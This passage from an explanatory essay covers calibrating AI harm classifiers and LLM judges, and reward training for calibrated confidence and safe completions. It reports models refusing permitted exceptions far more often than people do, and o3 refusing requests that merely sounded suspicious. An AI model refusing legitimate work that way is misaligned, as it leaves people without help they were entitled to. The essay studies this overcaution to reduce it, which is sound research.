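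Temperature scaling helped less than it had on the Instagram comments. It changed the average error on prompts by at most 2.2 points. On replies, it lowered the error of eight of the nine classifiers by up to 3.3 points and raised MD-Judge's by 3.1. One reason may be that Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on a single small dataset, XSTest, because platforms often have no labelled data of their own. On XSTest itself, Llama Guard's error fell from 20.5% to 9.4%.

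Temperature scaling also can't correct a wrong verdict. Llama Guard's calibration error was 68.1% on a set of harmful requests from HarmBench, so it must have confidently called most of them safe. Raising the temperature can lower a two-way classifier's confidence only to 50%, which is still far too high if most of the verdicts are wrong. The fitted temperature reduced the error only from 68.1% to 66.7%.

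Another fix, contextual calibration, needs no labelled data. The developer gives the classifier a blank input, divides its later probabilities by the ones it gave the blank, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Llama Guard 2 gave a blank prompt a 98.9% probability of being "safe". If it then gives a real prompt 95% for "safe" and 5% for "unsafe", dividing by 0.989 and 0.011 and rescaling raises "unsafe" from 5% to 83%. Unlike temperature scaling, this can reverse the verdict. Contextual calibration reduced Llama Guard 2's error on prompts from 22.9% to 20.0%, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1% and MD-Judge's error on replies from 11.4% to 33.3%. These failures aren't very surprising, because a blank message is harmless, so a high "safe" score for it needn't be a bias.

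Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, changed the training instead. Their classifier, LLaDA-Guard, estimates how probable the text would be given the label "unsafe" and given the label "safe", then compares the two. Because these estimates cover all of the words, the classifier should depend less on a few alarming ones.

| Classifier | Calibration error | Brier score | Log penalty |
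|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 8.8% | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9.5% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard | 10.9% | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 13.8% | 0.113 | 0.48 |

These are averages over seven benchmarks. The comparison may be unfair to Qwen3Guard, because Lek and colleagues ran it only in strict mode. Over half of Qwen3Guard's total calibration error came from two benchmarks. One was OpenAI's moderation data, where strict mode fits the labels poorly, and the other contained only harmless prompts with suspicious wording. On BeaverTails, Qwen3Guard was better calibrated than LLaDA-Guard.

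A separate test by Lek and colleagues looks more directly at which facts affect a verdict. They took 250 safe chatbot replies, attached each to a safe prompt and then to an unsafe one, and asked the classifiers to judge only the reply. With the unsafe prompt, the share of replies labeled unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It didn't change for ShieldGemma, probably because ShieldGemma uses separate instructions for prompts and replies. So changing the instructions can sometimes help as much as a new training method.

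*ProbGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that estimates the risk of an unsafe answer from the probabilities a chatbot computes for the first ten tokens (words or parts of words) of its reply. The researchers trained it to predict safety probabilities that they had estimated by sampling. A risk of 0.4 from such a system means that the chatbot would answer unsafely an estimated 40% of the time. It doesn't measure how harmful the answer is or how many people would object to it.

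### Rewarding calibrated probabilities

Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. *Beyond Binary Rewards* tests a reward that combines correctness with a Brier penalty. In the first experiments, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and sometimes removed paragraphs the model needed. Training for correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy and a 37% calibration error. Adding the Brier penalty reduced the calibration error to 3%, with accuracy at 62.1%.

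The benefit was smaller on unfamiliar questions. On six other datasets, the calibration error averaged 21% with the penalty, 46% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 40% before any reinforcement learning. A separate classifier that estimated whether the ordinary model's answers were correct reduced the error to 7% on HotpotQA and 24% on the other datasets. Such a classifier may work nearly as well as the penalty for a developer who can't change the judge.

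*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) later found that when models state their confidence in words, the values cluster on a few numbers even if training rewards calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests this may happen because training can reinforce only the values a model already produces. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time on one type of question but only ever states 95% or 100%. Its average Brier penalty is 0.54 when it states 95% and 0.60 when it states 100%. Stating 40% would lower the penalty to 0.24, but training can't reward that answer if the model never gives it.

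CREDO, the method in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, avoids this by reading the confidence from the model directly instead of having it write a number. It had the best accuracy and calibration in tests on mathematics and code. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the written numbers, but uses the confidence stated in the reasoning as well as in the answer.

These methods reward the probability of being correct, so someone must decide which answer to a mixed harm case is correct. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train models on the share of raters who chose each label. The method assumes that these shares represent the disagreement adequately, but the paper acknowledges that they may miss differences in expertise, background and context. The paper tests the method mostly on tasks with fairly structured label sets.

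Developers can also use LLM judges' probabilities as rewards when training other models. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) combined several judges to train a small model on medical and scientific questions. They gave confident judges more weight and excluded answers on which the judges strongly disagreed. The combination did better than every single judge, while a plain average of the judges' scores did not. Both steps could be risky for harm verdicts, because giving confident judges more weight favours those with polarised scores, and excluding disputed answers removes many of the mixed cases, which some dataset builders also remove.

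### What recalibration can't restore

An adjustment made after training can use only the model's output. If a judge gives the harassment reply 0.98 for "block" with and without the months of provocation, temperature scaling with T = 2 turns both scores into 0.83. The result looks more moderate, but the provocation still makes no difference. The twelve-number map would also treat the two cases the same. An operator could fit separate adjustments for provoked and unprovoked messages, but would need another system to detect the provocation.

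*Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) shows a related limit of recalibration outside harm detection. It tests a gate that decides which inputs a simple model can handle without too many errors. Three recalibration methods greatly reduced the gate's calibration error across 35 datasets, but the gate still couldn't safely send any more inputs to the simple model, mainly because it ranked them poorly.

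Training on votes could teach a model to take provocation into account if the raters did so and the model receives the relevant messages. The Instagram experiment gives only weak evidence that this happens. Removing the earlier comments in the thread, where any provocation would appear, lowered macro-F1 by 0.005 to 0.033, depending on the method of removal.

### Training models to make exceptions

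In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) tried to change how models weigh facts. They wrote ten scenarios, each with a simple policy and six versions of a case that breaks it. In one, a friend asks for flour that costs no more than $10, and the shop's price ranges from $10.01 to $25. In another, a shop accepts returns only in original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn.

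The 303 human participants took the size of the breach into account. When the flour cost one cent too much, 92.3% would buy it. When an address was 15 miles outside a delivery area, 90.6% refused the delivery, but 59.6% approved it when the address was only 0.01 miles outside. The models mostly refused regardless of the size of the breach.

Changing the prompt did little. GPT-4o still refused most exceptions when it had to reason from the consequences or from virtues such as honesty. In one answer about the extra cent, it argued that the friend might be upset. Step-by-step reasoning reduced GPT-4o-mini's average distance from the human refusal rate from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points. Training on human answers helped more. The table gives the same distance for two other models:

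| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Explanations from a different scenario | 23.6 | 15.8 |

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues conclude that models need to learn how people decide as well as what they decide. The GPT-4o results support this, especially since that model received only 50 explanations per scenario, compared with 303 yes-or-no answers. But the two GPT-4o figures cover slightly different sets of scenarios, and Gemini did better with the yes-or-no answers. Gemini was also closer to people on scenarios it hadn't trained on than on those it had, which is hard to explain if it was mainly learning case-specific reasons.

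A model could also get closer to people's judgments just by refusing less often. The researchers checked for this and rejected it as the reason the models trained on explanations improved. Some of the improvement may still come from the temperature setting used to generate answers. The untrained models ran at zero, while the main results for the trained models seem to come from a higher setting. On the Reddit dilemmas, raising the temperature alone brought models somewhat closer to people.

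The method is promising for harm judges because its test cases differ in only one fact, so it can show whether training made a judge take that fact into account. But the scenarios usually varied the size of a breach, and none tested provocation in a harmful message. The participants were also ordinary people, and trained moderators might follow the policy more strictly.

### Grading the reply instead of the request

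OpenAI used a graded reward to train GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) that earlier models learned to either comply or refuse, depending mostly on the user's apparent intent. In one example, a user asks what battery, wiring and current are needed to ignite a firework material from a distance. The older model o3 gave full instructions when the request sounded technical, but refused when a request for the same information sounded slightly more suspicious.

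The new method, safe completion, gives the model three options: a direct answer, general guidance without usable details, or a refusal that suggests alternatives. During reinforcement learning, one reward model scores the reply's safety from 0 to 1 and another scores its helpfulness from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two. With invented scores for the firework request, it might work like this:

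| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Some usable details | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| General guidance and safety standards | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Training favours the middle reply here because the reward model grades safety sensibly. If the reward model polarised its scores and gave the general guidance a 0, training would favour the bare refusal. The method therefore depends on a judge that can already give intermediate scores.

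Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training on two otherwise identical models. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, judged replies to 2,000 real user prompts. They considered 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. The share of clearly unsafe replies was a third lower with safe-completion training. On openly malicious requests about illegal acts, an automated grader found the safe-completion model slightly less safe, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were mostly minor.

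The unsafe replies that remained were also milder. Among unsafe replies to biology questions, 14.7% of GPT-5's posed a moderate or high risk, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the training method may not explain the whole gap.

Safe completion lets a model take a middle action without weighing a claimed good purpose more carefully. GPT-5 can give a fireworks technician and a would-be attacker the same general advice, and refuse outright only when someone states a clear intent to do harm. This works for dangerous information because the risk depends largely on what the reply contains. It would be less useful for the insult sent to a harasser, because the months of messages before the insult are the reason to judge it less severely.
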